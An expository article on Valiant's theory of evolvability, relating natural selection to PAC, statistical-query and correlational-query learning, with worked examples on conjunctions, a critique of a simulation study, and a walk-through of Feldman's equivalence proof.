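# Evolution as a learning process: natural selection compared with PAC and statistical-query learning

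## Learning from examples and adaptation by selection

Computational learning theory is the mathematical study of which rules a procedure can find from examples, and how many examples and how much computing time it needs. Natural selection is the process by which heritable traits that help organisms survive and reproduce become more common in a population. In *Evolvability*, the Harvard computer scientist Leslie Valiant (2009) treated Darwinian evolution as a form of learning from examples. He wanted to address a gap in evolutionary theory. Darwin had explained how selection could build something like an eye through many small improvements, but no theory gave a quantitative account of which mechanisms can evolve this way in realistic populations and times, and which are too complex. Learning theorists had been making a similar distinction between learnable and unlearnable rules since the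 1980s.

### Learning a rule from examples

The learner's inputs are combinations of n conditions, x1 to xn, each either on or off. The target function, f, assigns yes or no to every combination. The learner does not know f, only that it belongs to a concept class, the set of possible target functions. One such class contains the conjunctions, rules such as "yes exactly when x1 and x4 are both on". The learner receives combinations drawn at random from a probability distribution D, which it also does not know, each with its correct label. From these labelled examples it produces a hypothesis, h. The error of h is the probability that it disagrees with f on a new input drawn from D, or Pr(h(x) ≠ f(x)). Each mistake therefore counts in proportion to how often that combination occurs, so a hypothesis can have zero error even if it is wrong about combinations that never occur.

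Such a learner can't reasonably be expected to be perfect, since a rare situation may never come up in its sample. It also can't be expected to come close every time, since any sample may be unrepresentative by chance. *A Theory of the Learnable* (Valiant, 1984) allows for both problems and illustrates them with an urn. Someone draws marbles from a very large urn that holds S kinds in unknown proportions. They want the kinds they have seen to make up all but a fraction 1/h of the urn, with a chance of failure below 1/h. Valiant proved that 2h(S + ln h) draws are enough, whatever the proportions. For ten kinds and h = 100, that is about 2,900 draws.

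The general requirement is called PAC learning, for "probably approximately correct". In the modern form, given in Reyzin's (2020) survey *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms*, a concept class is efficiently PAC learnable if a single algorithm, for every target in the class, every distribution, and every ε and δ between 0 and 1, outputs a hypothesis with error at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The accuracy parameter ε corresponds to "approximately" and the confidence parameter δ to "probably". Both the number of examples and the running time must stay below some polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ, n and the size of the target's description. The definition is distribution-independent because the algorithm must work for every distribution. Many results are weaker and hold only for one distribution, most often the uniform one, in which all combinations are equally likely.

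The polynomial bound rules out exhaustive search. With 100 conditions there are 2^100 possible combinations, about 10^30, and just as many conjunctions of the plain conditions. A learner that tried every conjunction in turn would eventually find the right one, but the search would take far too long to finish. A procedure that takes n² steps needs only 10,000. Some polynomials, such as n^50, are also too large to be practical, though Valiant observes that natural processes with polynomial bounds usually turn out to have modest ones. The distinction between polynomial and exponential growth is, if anything, sharper for evolution than for computers, because a population of 10^30 large animals cannot exist.

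Some rules are easy to compute but probably impossible to learn efficiently. Valiant pointed out in 1984 that if a cipher stays secure even against an attacker who can obtain the encryption of any message, nobody can learn its encoding function from examples, because learning it would mean breaking the cipher.

### Statistical queries

One simple algorithm for conjunctions starts with all n variables in the hypothesis and strikes out each variable that is off in any example labeled yes, since such a variable cannot be part of the rule. Because one example is enough to strike out a variable, one wrong label can remove a variable that belongs to the rule. If random noise flips a fifth of the labels, the algorithm will soon strike out x1 and x4 along with everything else.

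Michael Kearns (1998) addressed this kind of noise in *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning from Statistical Queries*. Kearns's learner sends statistical queries to an oracle, an imaginary source of answers, and never sees an individual example. Each query consists of a tolerance τ and a function q, which takes an input and its label and has the value 0 or 1. The oracle returns some number within τ of the probability that q equals 1 on a random labelled example. To learn a conjunction, the learner can query how often xi is off while the label is yes. If xi belongs to the rule, the true answer is 0. If the rule is "x1 and x4" and all combinations are equally likely, the true answer for any other variable is 1/8. A tolerance of 1/20 is fine enough to separate the two cases, so n queries, one for each variable, are enough to identify the rule.

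A class is efficiently SQ learnable if the learner reaches error ε with polynomially many easily computed queries and tolerances no finer than one over a polynomial. The definition has no δ because the oracle is assumed always to answer within the tolerance, so there is no risk of an unlucky sample. A learner with real examples can estimate the oracle's answers by averaging q over a sample, so every SQ-learnable class is also PAC learnable. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 26,500 examples are enough to estimate one answer to within 0.01 with 99 percent confidence, and halving the tolerance quadruples that number.

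A learner that relies on averages can tolerate wrong labels because it can correct the averages for noise. Among inputs with x1 off, the true share of yes labels is 0. After a fifth of the labels are flipped at random, the share is 0.2. Among inputs with x2 off, the true share is 0.25 and the noisy share is 0.35. In general, a noise rate η turns a true share P into η + (1 − 2η)P. Given η, a learner can solve for P and recover the true shares of 0 and 0.25. Kearns used this correction to prove that any class that is efficiently SQ learnable is also efficiently learnable from examples with random label noise, at any noise rate below one half. The number of examples needed grows roughly as 1/(1 − 2η)², which increases without limit as η approaches one half.

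A learner loses surprisingly little by giving up individual examples. Kearns went through the learning algorithms of the time and found an SQ version for practically every class that had an efficient PAC algorithm, including conjunctions and axis-aligned rectangles. The notable exception was the class of parity functions, whose value depends on whether the number of 1s in a hidden subset of the input bits is odd or even.

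### Variation, inheritance and reproduction

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* starts from three conditions for selection that the geneticist Richard Lewontin listed in 1970. Individuals in a population differ in form, physiology or behaviour. Those differences affect their rates of survival and reproduction, or fitness. Fitness is heritable, meaning that parents who leave many descendants tend to have offspring who do the same. Darwin's example was a wolf with unusually long legs, which catches more prey, leaves more cubs, and passes the long legs on to them.

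Philosophers have disputed whether these conditions are quite right, since a population can meet all of them without changing. Selection may hold several variants in balance, for instance, or the long-legged wolves with the most cubs may happen to be the ones whose cubs do not resemble them. A more important gap for a comparison with learning is that Lewontin's conditions determine whether a population is subject to selection, but not how good its traits will become or how soon.

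An organism's genotype is its type of hereditary make-up, mostly DNA, and its phenotype is its set of characteristics, such as size, metabolism or behaviour. Wilhelm Johannsen coined both words in 1909, after breeding experiments with beans, but gave them a more statistical meaning. Dietrich and DiMarco (2026), in *The Genotype/Phenotype Distinction*, describe the relation between the two as many-to-many, meaning that different genotypes can yield the same phenotype and one genotype can yield different phenotypes.

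Populations also change by chance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Genetic Drift* develops the philosopher John Beatty's distinction between discriminate and indiscriminate sampling. In selection, heritable differences between organisms help cause differences in how many offspring they leave, whereas in random drift they play no causal part. A blindfolded person who takes balls from an urn of mixed colours samples indiscriminately, and a small handful may well have quite different proportions from the urn. Drift is stronger in small populations for the same reason.

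Under non-Lamarckian inheritance, an organism's genes do not transmit what it learned during its life. If a wolf discovers where deer cross a river, its cubs must learn this from the parent or for themselves. Not all biological inheritance works this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inheritance Systems* covers a dispute over systems with "Lamarckian" aspects, through which some acquired traits do reach offspring.

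### Selection as a learner

Valiant's proposal pairs the two vocabularies term by term. In a short statement for a general scientific meeting, Valiant (2013), in *Biological Evolution as a Form of Learning*, identified the targets of learning with the functions of highest fitness, and the examples with experiences. The fuller version runs like this:

| Learning theory | Natural selection |
|---|---|
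| Target function | Ideal function: the organism's best response to every combination of conditions |
| Hypothesis | Genome, or more exactly the function that the organism computes because of it |
| Labelled examples | Life experiences, each with a benefit or a penalty |
| Score | Fitness, as the average of those benefits and penalties |
| Step of the search | Mutation, which selection then keeps or discards |

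In Valiant's running example, each xi records whether a cell is currently making protein i, and the ideal function specifies whether the cell would do best to make another protein. The cell gains 1 from each experience in which its circuit agrees with the ideal function and loses 1 from each in which it disagrees. The organism's performance is the average of these values over the distribution of experiences. It lies between −1 and 1 and equals 1 minus twice the error. Suppose that the ideal function is "x1 and x4", that all combinations are equally likely, and that the present circuit responds to x1 alone. The circuit is wrong a quarter of the time, so its performance is 0.5. A mutation that adds x4 raises the performance to 1. A mutation that adds x2 instead leaves it at 0.5, and one that drops x1, so that the cell always makes the protein, lowers it to −0.5.

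Selection has much less information to work with than learning from examples does. A learning algorithm can eliminate a variable after one informative example, but under non-Lamarckian inheritance no single experience can edit the genome. Selection also cannot use Kearns's query about how often xi is off while the label is yes. Only total performance across experiences affects the next generation. Valiant imposes this restriction because the path from genotype to phenotype may be extremely complicated, so that nothing in the process could translate the details of an experience into a suitable change of the genes. Under these assumptions, anything selection can reach is SQ learnable, and therefore PAC learnable, but the converse does not hold.

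Natural selection does not fit the learning framework perfectly. Lewontin's conditions include no target, and many biologists would be uneasy with one. Valiant deliberately adopted a target because, he argued, theories built around competition and survival had not explained which mechanisms can evolve with feasible resources. Also, a PAC learner ends with one hypothesis, while a population carries many genomes at once. Valiant's model follows a single line of descent through them. Chance enters the model mainly as sampling error. With too few experiences, a worse mutant can look as good as its parent and may replace it.

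### Three claims about evolution and learning

People who call evolution a learning process may mean that selection has the same mathematical form as a learning rule, that it resembles the training of neural networks, or that it meets a learning guarantee. Writers often treat these claims as the same, although evidence for one may not support another.

There is good support for the claim that natural selection and common learning algorithms follow equations of the same form. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, starts from the Price equation, an identity from evolutionary biology that splits the change in a population's average trait into a part due to selection and a part due to changes in the trait itself. Suppose half the wolves in a population have 80 cm legs and half have 90 cm legs, with relative fitnesses of 0.9 and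 1.1. The part due to selection is the variance of leg length (25) times the slope of fitness on leg length (0.02 per cm), so selection raises the average by 0.5 cm. Frank shows that Bayesian updating, Newton's method and stochastic gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks, all have this structure: a slope multiplied by something that rescales it, plus terms for bias and noise. But Frank also calls the law, as first derived, "simply a notational partition of change". The Price equation holds for any change in an average, even in a population that never comes near a good solution, so it cannot distinguish what selection can learn from what it cannot.

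*Toward a theory of evolution as multilevel learning* (Vanchurin, Wolf and colleagues, 2022) treats replication and natural selection as emerging from the dynamics of learning, which makes learning the more basic notion. This thesis is much more ambitious than Frank's, but it too concerns the form of the process.

In the comparison with neural networks, evolution adjusts genes as training adjusts a network's weights, the numerical strengths of its connections. *Geometric framework for biological evolution* (2026) pairs the genotype with the weights, the phenotype with the states of the neurons, and negative fitness with the loss, the quantity that training reduces. Part of its argument is a possible link between genetic covariance and the noise in the process, which is motivated by learning theory rather than derived from biology. *Evolutionary Connectionism* (Watson, Mills and colleagues,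 2015) instead compares a network's connections to the interactions between genes during development, which selection can strengthen or weaken much as learning alters connections. Neither pairing establishes how well selection learns. A network may train successfully on a problem for which nobody has a theorem, and selection could provably learn some class of targets without working like gradient descent.

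A guarantee is a theorem that, for every target in a stated class, the process comes within ε of the best performance with high probability, using polynomial resources. Observing that selection accumulates improvements is not enough to establish one, as a familiar example shows. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (Arthur, 2026) analyses a combination lock with 23 wheels of 26 letters each, which Richard Dawkins used to explain Darwinism. Guessing whole combinations at one per second would take about 10^25 years. If each wheel stays put once it shows the right letter, the expected time falls to about ten minutes, even if the letters must be found in a fixed order and the population is one.

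Arthur is right that this contrast makes cumulative selection a plausible explanation of complex adaptations. But the search is fast because the lock responds to each correct letter separately. If it responded only to the complete phrase, the search would again take 10^25 years, even with variation, inheritance and selection all still in place. Whether selection can find a given ideal function therefore depends on whether partly correct versions of it perform measurably better than their neighbours, which in turn depends on the class of functions and the distribution of experiences.

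## Valiant's definition of an evolvable function

Valiant's 2009 definition specifies a measure of performance, a set of neighbours and a limit on the evidence. A theory needs all three to determine whether a partly correct circuit performs measurably better than its neighbours. The definition's limits are polynomials in n, the number of conditions, and in 1/ε, where ε is the permitted shortfall from perfect performance.

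The measure is performance, the average benefit per experience. If yes counts as +1 and no as −1, and r is the function that an organism's genome produces, its performance against the ideal function f over the distribution D is

Perf_f(r, D) = Σ f(x) r(x) D(x),

with one term for each of the 2^n combinations x. No organism could compute this sum, because it will never meet most of the combinations. Selection acts instead on the empirical performance, which is the average of f(x)r(x) over s random experiences from D.

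### One generation of mutation and selection

Each genome has a neighbourhood, which consists of the genome itself and the mutants it can turn into. The neighbourhood can have only polynomially many members, since a finite population can carry only a limited number of variants. Each member must also arise with a probability of at least one over a polynomial. A rarer mutant would have too few carriers, and so too few experiences, for selection to act on its advantage.

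Every member of the neighbourhood then goes through s experiences. A mutant that scores at least t above its parent, where t is the tolerance, is beneficial. One that scores less than this but no more than t below the parent is neutral. Any mutant that scores lower is harmful and disappears. If there are any beneficial mutants, one of them founds the next generation. Otherwise a neutral one does, possibly the unchanged parent. Within the chosen group, a mutant's chance of surviving depends on how often the mutation arises, not on how well it performs, so a mutant that barely qualifies as beneficial is as likely to be chosen as the best one if both are equally common.

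The tolerance t cannot be arbitrarily small, because distinguishing a minute gain from no gain would take more than polynomially many experiences. If t were very large, every mutant would count as neutral, and a lineage could discard what it had evolved and return to a convenient starting genome. Valiant rules this out by confining t between two polynomial bounds, with the lower at least a fixed power of the upper.

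A class of ideal functions is evolvable over D if a single choice of genomes, mutation procedure and tolerances works for every function in the class. From any starting genome, and for every ε, the lineage must reach a performance above 1 − ε with probability above 1 − ε, within a polynomial number of generations. An organism with that performance gives the wrong response in fewer than ε/2 of its experiences. The parameter ε sets both the accuracy and the confidence, for which PAC learning uses separate parameters, ε and δ. The definition would be trivial if the mutation procedure could depend on the target, since for any one function there is a procedure that writes that function into the genome. Valiant calls a class evolvable without qualification if it is evolvable over every distribution, and he left open whether any significant class is.

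### A worked example

Suppose there are ten conditions, all combinations are equally likely, and the ideal function is x1x2x3, short for "x1 and x2 and x3". This function gives yes on one input in eight. A genome is also a conjunction of literals, where a literal is a condition or its negation. The empty conjunction has no literals and always gives yes.

| Genome | Share of inputs it gets wrong | Performance |
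|---|---|---|
| empty | 7/8 | −3/4 |
| x4 | 1/2 | 0 |
| x1 | 3/8 | 1/4 |
| x1x4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| x1x2 | 1/8 | 3/4 |
| x1x2x4 | 1/8 | 3/4 |
| x1x2x3x4 | 1/16 | 7/8 |
| x1x2x3 | 0 | 1 |

Adding the condition x4 to the empty conjunction raises performance by 3/4, even though x4 is irrelevant to the ideal function. The empty conjunction answers yes far too often, and adding x4 changes a random half of those answers to no. Most of the changed answers were wrong, so performance rises. Diochnos and Turán derive the general rule in *On Evolvability*. If the genome has k literals and still lacks u of the ideal ones, adding a wrong literal changes performance by 2^(−k) × (1 − 2^(1−u)). The change is positive when two or more ideal literals are missing, zero when one is missing, and negative when none is.

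At the start, all ten possible additions are beneficial, and seven of them are wrong. Since selection does not favour the best of the beneficial mutants, the lineage will probably begin with a wrong literal. It might go from x4 to x1x4, then to x1x2x4, and then to x1x2x3x4. At that point x4 only changes correct yes answers to no, so deleting it raises performance from 7/8 to 1. The lineage could also have swapped x4 for x3 when it was at x1x2x4, gaining 1/4 in a single mutation.

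### Why monotone conjunctions are evolvable

A conjunction is monotone if it contains no negated variables. Valiant proved that monotone conjunctions are evolvable over the uniform distribution. With n variables there are 2^n possible targets, but the process needs only about n² mutants per generation, produced by adding a variable, deleting one, or swapping one for another.

The proof sets a length q, roughly log2(n/ε), and begins with the case where the target and the genome both have at most q literals. Adding a missing target literal, or swapping it in for a wrong one, then always raises performance by at least 2^(−2q). Deleting a target literal, or swapping it for a wrong one, always lowers performance. Because 2^(−2q) is of order (ε/n)², a polynomial number of experiences is enough to detect such a change, though Valiant's bound on that number is of order (n/ε)^6.

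The lineage therefore passes through two phases. In the first, ideal literals accumulate and stay, while wrong ones may be gained and lost. Each missing literal is equally likely to appear, so the waiting time is that of the coupon collector problem, at most on the order of n log(n/ε) generations. The second phase begins once all the ideal literals are present. The only beneficial mutations are then deletions of wrong literals, and after at most about n of these the genome matches the target.

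Two cases remain. If the starting genome is longer than q, it outputs yes so rarely that deleting a literal hardly changes its performance. Valiant sets a larger tolerance for such genomes so that deletions count as neutral, and the genome drifts down to length q. If the target is longer than q, both the target and any genome of about q literals almost always output no. They therefore agree on nearly every input, and the genome's performance exceeds 1 − ε even if it contains none of the target's literals.

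Diochnos and Turán later shortened the analysis. A lineage that starts from a short genome needs at most 2q generations, where q is log2(3/ε) rounded up. For ε = 0.05, the limit is 12 generations, regardless of the number of conditions.

They also found that the same algorithm can fail when the inputs are not uniform. In their example, the target is x1x2, x1 and x2 are each on a third of the time, and every other condition is on a tenth of the time. A long conjunction of wrong literals is almost never true, so nearly all its errors fall on the one input in nine where the target is true, and its performance is about 7/9. Replacing one of the rarer conditions with x1 makes the conjunction true more often, but mostly on inputs where the target is false, so performance falls. With 840 or more conditions, a lineage that starts from the empty conjunction gets stuck at such a long, wrong conjunction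 with a probability of at least 0.9.

The trap comes from the particular mutations, not from conjunctions in general. In *On the Evolution of Monotone Conjunctions*, Diochnos extends the method to distributions in which every condition is on with the same probability, and cites Feldman's proof that a different procedure evolves conjunctions over any fixed distribution.

### Evolvable target pursuit

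A conjunction is simple compared with a cell's circuitry. Valiant explains complex mechanisms through evolvable target pursuit, in which evolution runs through a series of stages, each with its own ideal function. A first stage might produce a circuit for x1x2 and another for x3x4, because each benefits the organism. The outputs of these circuits then serve as new conditions, from which a second stage can evolve "x1x2 or x3x4". Any number of layers can build up this way, as long as each layer benefits the organism by itself when it appears. Each stage starts from the genome that the previous stage produced, which is another reason to require success from any starting genome.

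A monotone DNF (disjunctive normal form) is an "or" of several monotone conjunctions. Valiant had asked whether this class is evolvable under uniform inputs, and Foroughmand-Araabi, Goliaei and Golla (2026) proved in *Non-Evolvability of Monotone DNF under the Uniform Distribution* that it is not. No mutation procedure can reliably bring the error down to 1 percent for every such target with polynomial resources, even with unlimited computing time. This holds even for targets in which the number of conjunctions grows more slowly than any power of n. Selection that rewards only the finished function will therefore fail on some of these targets, whereas selection that rewards each conjunction separately may build the same function in two stages.

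A theorem about uniform inputs does not automatically apply to the second step, because the output of x1x2 is on a quarter of the time, not half. If all the conjunctions have the same length and share no conditions, Diochnos's extension to equally biased inputs applies, since a disjunction is a conjunction with every answer and input reversed. Overlapping conjunctions have correlated outputs, and the available guarantee for them comes from Feldman's more general procedure.

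The larger difficulty is explaining where the sequence of targets comes from. Valiant attributes it to a fortunate combination of the environment and the results of earlier stages, but his theory does not predict how often such a combination occurs. The theory explains how a complex mechanism could evolve given a suitable series of rewards, but it does not show that the mechanisms found in cells had such a series. It does predict, qualitatively, that if only simple classes are evolvable in a single stage, evolved systems should consist of many small parts with separate roles. Biologists do observe such modularity, although it could have other explanations.

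### The model's idealisations

The ideal function stays fixed within a stage, whereas real environments change. Kanade, Valiant and Vaughan (2010), in *Evolution with Drifting Targets*, proved that every evolvable class remains evolvable if the target drifts slowly enough, meaning that its value changes on no more than a small, inverse-polynomial share of inputs in each generation. For monotone conjunctions under uniform inputs, the guarantee covers changes on a share of up to ε²/144, or about one input in 58,000 when ε is 0.05. Short conjunctions cannot change this gradually. Going from x1x2x3 to x1x2x4, for example, alters the answer on one input in eight. Only a conjunction of 15 or more literals, which is almost never true, can change at all within that limit. Under the original definition, a lineage loses performance when the target changes abruptly, but it can then evolve towards the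 new target from wherever it is.

The model also lets only one genome survive each generation. In a real population, a beneficial mutant begins as a single individual, and its descendants may need many generations to displace the others, so the model's generation counts omit a good deal of time. Valiant argues that one survivor is enough to determine which classes can evolve. A population of N genomes can be represented as one long genome in which the first segment determines performance and the rest are a reserve. A mutation may rotate the segments, so any segment can come first. Splicing segments together would represent recombination, which can reduce the number of generations. The exact selection rule seems to matter little, since Kanade and colleagues cite a result of Feldman's that the same classes are evolvable if selection always takes one of the best mutants instead of any beneficial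 one.

The model's treatment of mutation is its most questionable idealisation. *A Complete Characterization of Statistical Query Learning with Applications to Evolvability* (2010) divides the model into a performance landscape, a mutation algorithm and a selection rule. The ideal function and the distribution determine the landscape, but the mutation algorithm can be any randomised polynomial-time procedure. That includes the point mutations, duplications and deletions known from DNA, and elaborate computations that no cell carries out. *Attribute-Efficient Evolvability of Linear Functions* (2013) calls these resources "the most generous while remaining feasible", and notes that Feldman's general method of constructing evolutionary processes may need arbitrarily complex representations.

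Allowing any efficient mutation procedure strengthens the negative results, because a class that is not evolvable with any such procedure is not evolvable with the one organisms use. It also weakens the positive results, since a proof that some procedure works does not show that organisms use it. This is less of a problem for the theorem on conjunctions than for most, because adding, deleting and swapping inputs are at least plausible changes to a regulatory circuit. But even there, the mutation procedure and the tolerance depend on ε, which assumes that the required accuracy is somehow built into the genome in advance.

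### A simulation of the model

Fidalgo and Ye (2025), in *Simulating Evolvability as a Learning Algorithm*, ran the model on a computer with six classes of function. These were conjunctions and disjunctions, each in a monotone version and a general version that allows negations, as well as majority functions, which give yes when at least half of their inputs are on, and parity functions. For n = 5, 10, 20, 30 and 50, the program evolved genomes towards randomly chosen targets with 1,000 experiences per generation and a tolerance of 0.01. A run succeeded if its performance exceeded 0.95 on 5,000 test inputs. Fidalgo and Ye then repeated the experiment with neutral mutations forbidden. Under uniform inputs they obtained these results:

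| Class | Neutral mutations allowed | Neutral mutations forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Monotone conjunctions and disjunctions | Succeed at every n, in 1.0 to 1.2 generations | Succeed at every n, in 1 to 2 generations |
| General conjunctions | Succeed, except for a dip to 80% at n = 10 | Dip to 40% at n = 10 |
| General disjunctions | Succeed, except for a dip to 40% at n = 10 | Dip to 80% at n = 10 |
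| Majority | Succeeds up to n = 30, 60% at n = 50 | 60% at n = 10, none from n = 20 |
| Parity | Succeeds only at n = 5 | Never succeeds |

Fidalgo and Ye take the results for monotone functions as confirmation of Valiant's theorem, but the test is close to trivial at large n. If the program includes each variable in the target with probability one half, a target on 20 variables has about ten literals and outputs yes on roughly one input in 1,000. A genome that always outputs no then has a performance of 0.998. Diochnos and Turán's bound implies that every conjunction of six or more literals passes the 0.95 threshold against every target of seven or more, whichever literals they contain. With random targets and random starting genomes, about 92 percent of pairs meet this condition at n = 20, and 99.9 percent at n = 30. The program first checks for success after one generation, so most of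 these runs would pass the first check without selection. The same holds for disjunctions, with yes and no exchanged.

The speed at n = 5 is odd for the opposite reason. Two different functions of five bits disagree on at least 1/32 of inputs, so any function other than the target has a performance of at most 0.9375, and only an exact match can pass. But only about a third of random pairs of monotone conjunctions on five variables differ by at most one addition, deletion or swap. An average of about one generation suggests that the program starts closer to the target, or takes larger steps, than Valiant's algorithm.

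This casts doubt on Fidalgo and Ye's explanation of the dip at n = 10. They propose that a space of 2^10 hypotheses is large enough to contain wide plateaus, where most mutations are neutral, but too small for drift to escape them reliably. (With negations allowed, the number of conjunctions is actually 3^10, or 59,049.) A simpler explanation is target length. At n = 10 a typical target has five literals, and a genome that never responds scores 0.9375, just short of the threshold. This may be the only size they tried at which the search is long and success still requires finding the right literals. Repeating the runs with three-literal targets at every n would distinguish between the two explanations.

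Plateaus probably play some part for general conjunctions. Suppose the target is x1x2x3 and the genome is "not x1, not x2 and not x3". The two are never true together, and performance is 1/2. Correcting one of the three signs changes nothing, because the other two still conflict with the target. Adding irrelevant literals improves performance by making the genome true less often, but cannot raise it above 3/4. Kanade and colleagues avoided this problem with a mutation that can reverse any subset of the signs at once, and so proved in 2010 that general conjunctions are evolvable under uniform inputs. Fidalgo and Ye describe the question as unsettled.

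The sample is also too small. The average of 1,000 values of +1 or −1 has a standard error of up to 0.032, three times the tolerance that the program is supposed to apply. By Hoeffding's inequality, estimating a single performance to within 0.01 with 99 percent confidence takes about 106,000 experiences. The program scores all mutants in a generation on the same sample, so chance affects a comparison only through the inputs on which parent and mutant differ. Even so, the step from x1x2 to x1x2x4 in the worked example, which has no true effect on performance, would appear beneficial about a third of the time with 1,000 shared experiences. A program like this that forbids neutral mutations will still accept many of them as apparent improvements.

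The paper is inconsistent about how many runs its percentages are based on. In one place it reports 30 runs for the standard experiment and 5 for each variant, and in another it reports 30 for all of them. Every success rate it reports is a multiple of 20 percent, which is what five runs would produce. If there were five runs, 40 percent means two successful runs and 80 percent means four. The paper also gives the limit on generations as 500 in the text but 1,000 in the printed algorithm.

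Fidalgo and Ye conclude that forbidding neutral mutations deepens the dip in success rate at n = 10. Their figures support this for general conjunctions, but the success rate for general disjunctions doubled. The two classes are symmetric under uniform inputs and should have the same true success rate, so the gap between their measured rates is a fair indication of the noise.

The collapse of majority functions is harder to attribute to chance, since runs at n = 20 and n = 30 stopped succeeding entirely when only beneficial mutations could survive. The target of those runs is less certain. The paper defines majority over all the input bits but typically gives genomes only ten of them, and a majority of ten bits out of 20 has a performance of only about 0.5 against the majority of all 20. The successful runs must have had targets defined over fewer bits, or genomes with more inputs, than the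 paper describes.

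## Why selection can ask only correlational queries

When a simulated lineage fails, as the majority runs did at n = 20, the cause may be the mutation procedure rather than selection. To find out what selection could do with the best possible procedure, we need a description of the evolvable classes that doesn't refer to mutation. Vitaly Feldman gave one in 2008 by proving that a class is evolvable exactly when it is learnable from correlational statistical queries.

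A correlational statistical query, or CSQ, consists of a tolerance τ and a function φ that assigns each input a value between −1 and 1. The oracle returns a number within τ of E[φ(x)f(x)], the average over D of φ times the target. The true value is 1 if φ always agrees with the target, −1 if it always disagrees, and 0 if it predicts the target no better than a coin toss. A class is efficiently CSQ learnable if it is efficiently SQ learnable with these queries alone. Kearns's general queries can combine the input and the label in any way, while a CSQ can only multiply the label by a function of the input.

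### From evolution to queries

The performance of a genome r is E[f(x)r(x)], which is the answer to a CSQ with φ = r. A learner can therefore simulate a lineage. It stores the current genome, runs the mutation procedure to list the mutants, and sends one query for each. It then uses the answers to sort the mutants into beneficial, neutral and harmful, and picks a survivor by Valiant's rule. Reyzin calls this direction of the equivalence immediate, and *Attribute-Efficient Evolvability of Linear Functions* calls the learner's queries "performance queries".

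A real lineage scores mutants on s random experiences, so a mutant near the boundary between neutral and beneficial may fall on either side by chance. An oracle's errors need not be random, and could always push such a mutant to the same side. The learner can restore the randomness by simulating the score. Each experience contributes either +1 or −1, so the distribution of a mutant's score depends only on s and its true performance. The learner can therefore take the oracle's answer and toss s coins with the matching bias. The probability of any outcome then differs from the real one by at most sτ/2. This difference is negligible over the whole run if τ is small enough, and τ can still be one over a polynomial.

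Because this argument works for every mutation procedure that Valiant's model allows, a class that is not CSQ learnable is not evolvable.

### From queries to evolution

The converse is harder to prove. A learner can ask about any φ it can compute and use the answers in any way, while a lineage can only keep or discard mutants. Feldman designed mutations so that whether a particular mutant survives reveals the answer to a yes-or-no question. Feldman's *Robustness of Evolvability* simplified the proof a year later so that a single tolerance t works for every genome. The steps below follow that version.

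The learner's queries must first be converted into yes-or-no comparisons, because whether a mutant survives provides only about one bit of information. A comparison with threshold θ and tolerance τ must return 1 if the correlation is at least θ + τ and 0 if it is at most θ − τ. Either answer is acceptable in between. By binary search, a learner can replace a query of tolerance τ with ⌈log2(1/τ)⌉ + 1 comparisons of tolerance τ/2, which is eight comparisons when τ = 0.01. The thresholds can all be kept at least τ/2 away from zero, which is necessary because a later step divides by θ. They can also all be positive, since comparing the correlation of φ with a negative threshold is equivalent to comparing the correlation of −φ with a positive one.

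Suppose the learner now makes q comparisons, each with tolerance τ. The lineage starts from a genome that ignores its input and tosses a coin, so its performance is 0. (Valiant's model allows genomes whose responses are partly random.) To find out whether φ passes the threshold θ, the mutation procedure produces a variant that gives φ's answer with probability τ/(qθ), in place of some of the coin tosses. Coin tosses contribute nothing to performance on average, so the variant's gain over its parent is

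τ/(qθ) × E[φ(x)f(x)].

With t set to τ/q, this gain reaches t exactly when the correlation reaches θ, so the variant is beneficial if and only if the answer is yes. Measured performance differs slightly from true performance, but if each measurement is accurate to within τ²/(2q), the effective threshold moves by no more than τ, which the comparison allows.

The lineage also has to record the answer, because the learner's next query may depend on it. Each genome therefore carries a string of 0s and 1s that has no effect on its responses. In each generation the procedure produces two variants. One adds φ and appends a 1 to the string. The other appends a 0 and computes the same function as its parent, so it is always neutral. If the answer is yes, the variant with the 1 is beneficial and selection must take it, however rarely it arises. If the answer is no, both variants may be neutral, and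 the more frequent one will probably survive. The procedure therefore produces the variant with the 1 with a probability of only ε/(4(q + 1)), and the population must be large enough for it to appear.

After q generations, the record contains a valid answer to every comparison. The mutation procedure then computes the hypothesis the learner would output given those answers and writes it into the genome. If this hypothesis counts as harmful, the current genome already performs better, which is good enough. For a learner that uses random numbers, the first mutation also writes those numbers into the genome.

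### A run with two comparisons

Suppose a cell should make a protein exactly when a particular one of four other proteins is present, but which one is unknown. All combinations of the four are equally likely, and each xi is +1 if protein i is present and −1 if it is absent. Two comparisons are enough to identify the target. The first tests whether the correlation of (x1 + x2)/2 with the target is above 1/4. The true correlation is 1/2 if the target is x1 or x2, and 0 if it is x3 or x4. If the answer is yes, the second comparison tests x1 against the same threshold. Otherwise, it tests x3. With τ = 1/8 and q = 2, each variant gives the new function's answer a quarter of the time, and a mutation is beneficial if it gains at least 1/16.

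If the target is x2, the run goes like this:

| Generation | Record | Response | Performance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | empty | coin toss | 0 | starting genome |
| 1 | 1 | (x1 + x2)/2 a quarter of the time | 1/8 | beneficial, survives |
| 1 | 0 | coin toss | 0 | neutral, disappears |
| 2 | 11 | as parent, plus x1 a quarter of the time | 1/8 | neutral but rare, disappears |
| 2 | 10 | as parent | 1/8 | neutral and common, survives |
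| 3 | none | x2 | 1 | beneficial, survives |

To respond with (x1 + x2)/2, the cell follows x1 and x2 when they agree and picks one of the two at random, with equal probability, when they differ. For ε = 0.05, the variant with the 1 arises in about one birth in 240. It is selected in generation 1 despite its rarity, but in generation 2 it has no advantage and is selected only about one time in 240. If it were selected in generation 2, the run would fail, because the learner's output for the record 11 is x1. That output performs worse than the genome carrying the record, so the lineage would stay at 1/8 permanently.

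In this example, reaching the accuracy that Feldman's proof requires would take about 950,000 experiences per variant, by Hoeffding's inequality. A learner that saw individual labelled examples could identify the target with 95 percent confidence after six examples.

### Starting points and weaker selection

The run above began from the coin-tossing genome, but Valiant's definition requires success from any starting point. Feldman's solution is to add more and more coin tosses to a genome, in steps too small to count as harmful, until its performance is 0 and the simulation can begin. He calls this "fairly unnatural". It also defeats the purpose of the requirement, which was to ensure that organisms could adapt to new conditions without first losing their existing abilities.

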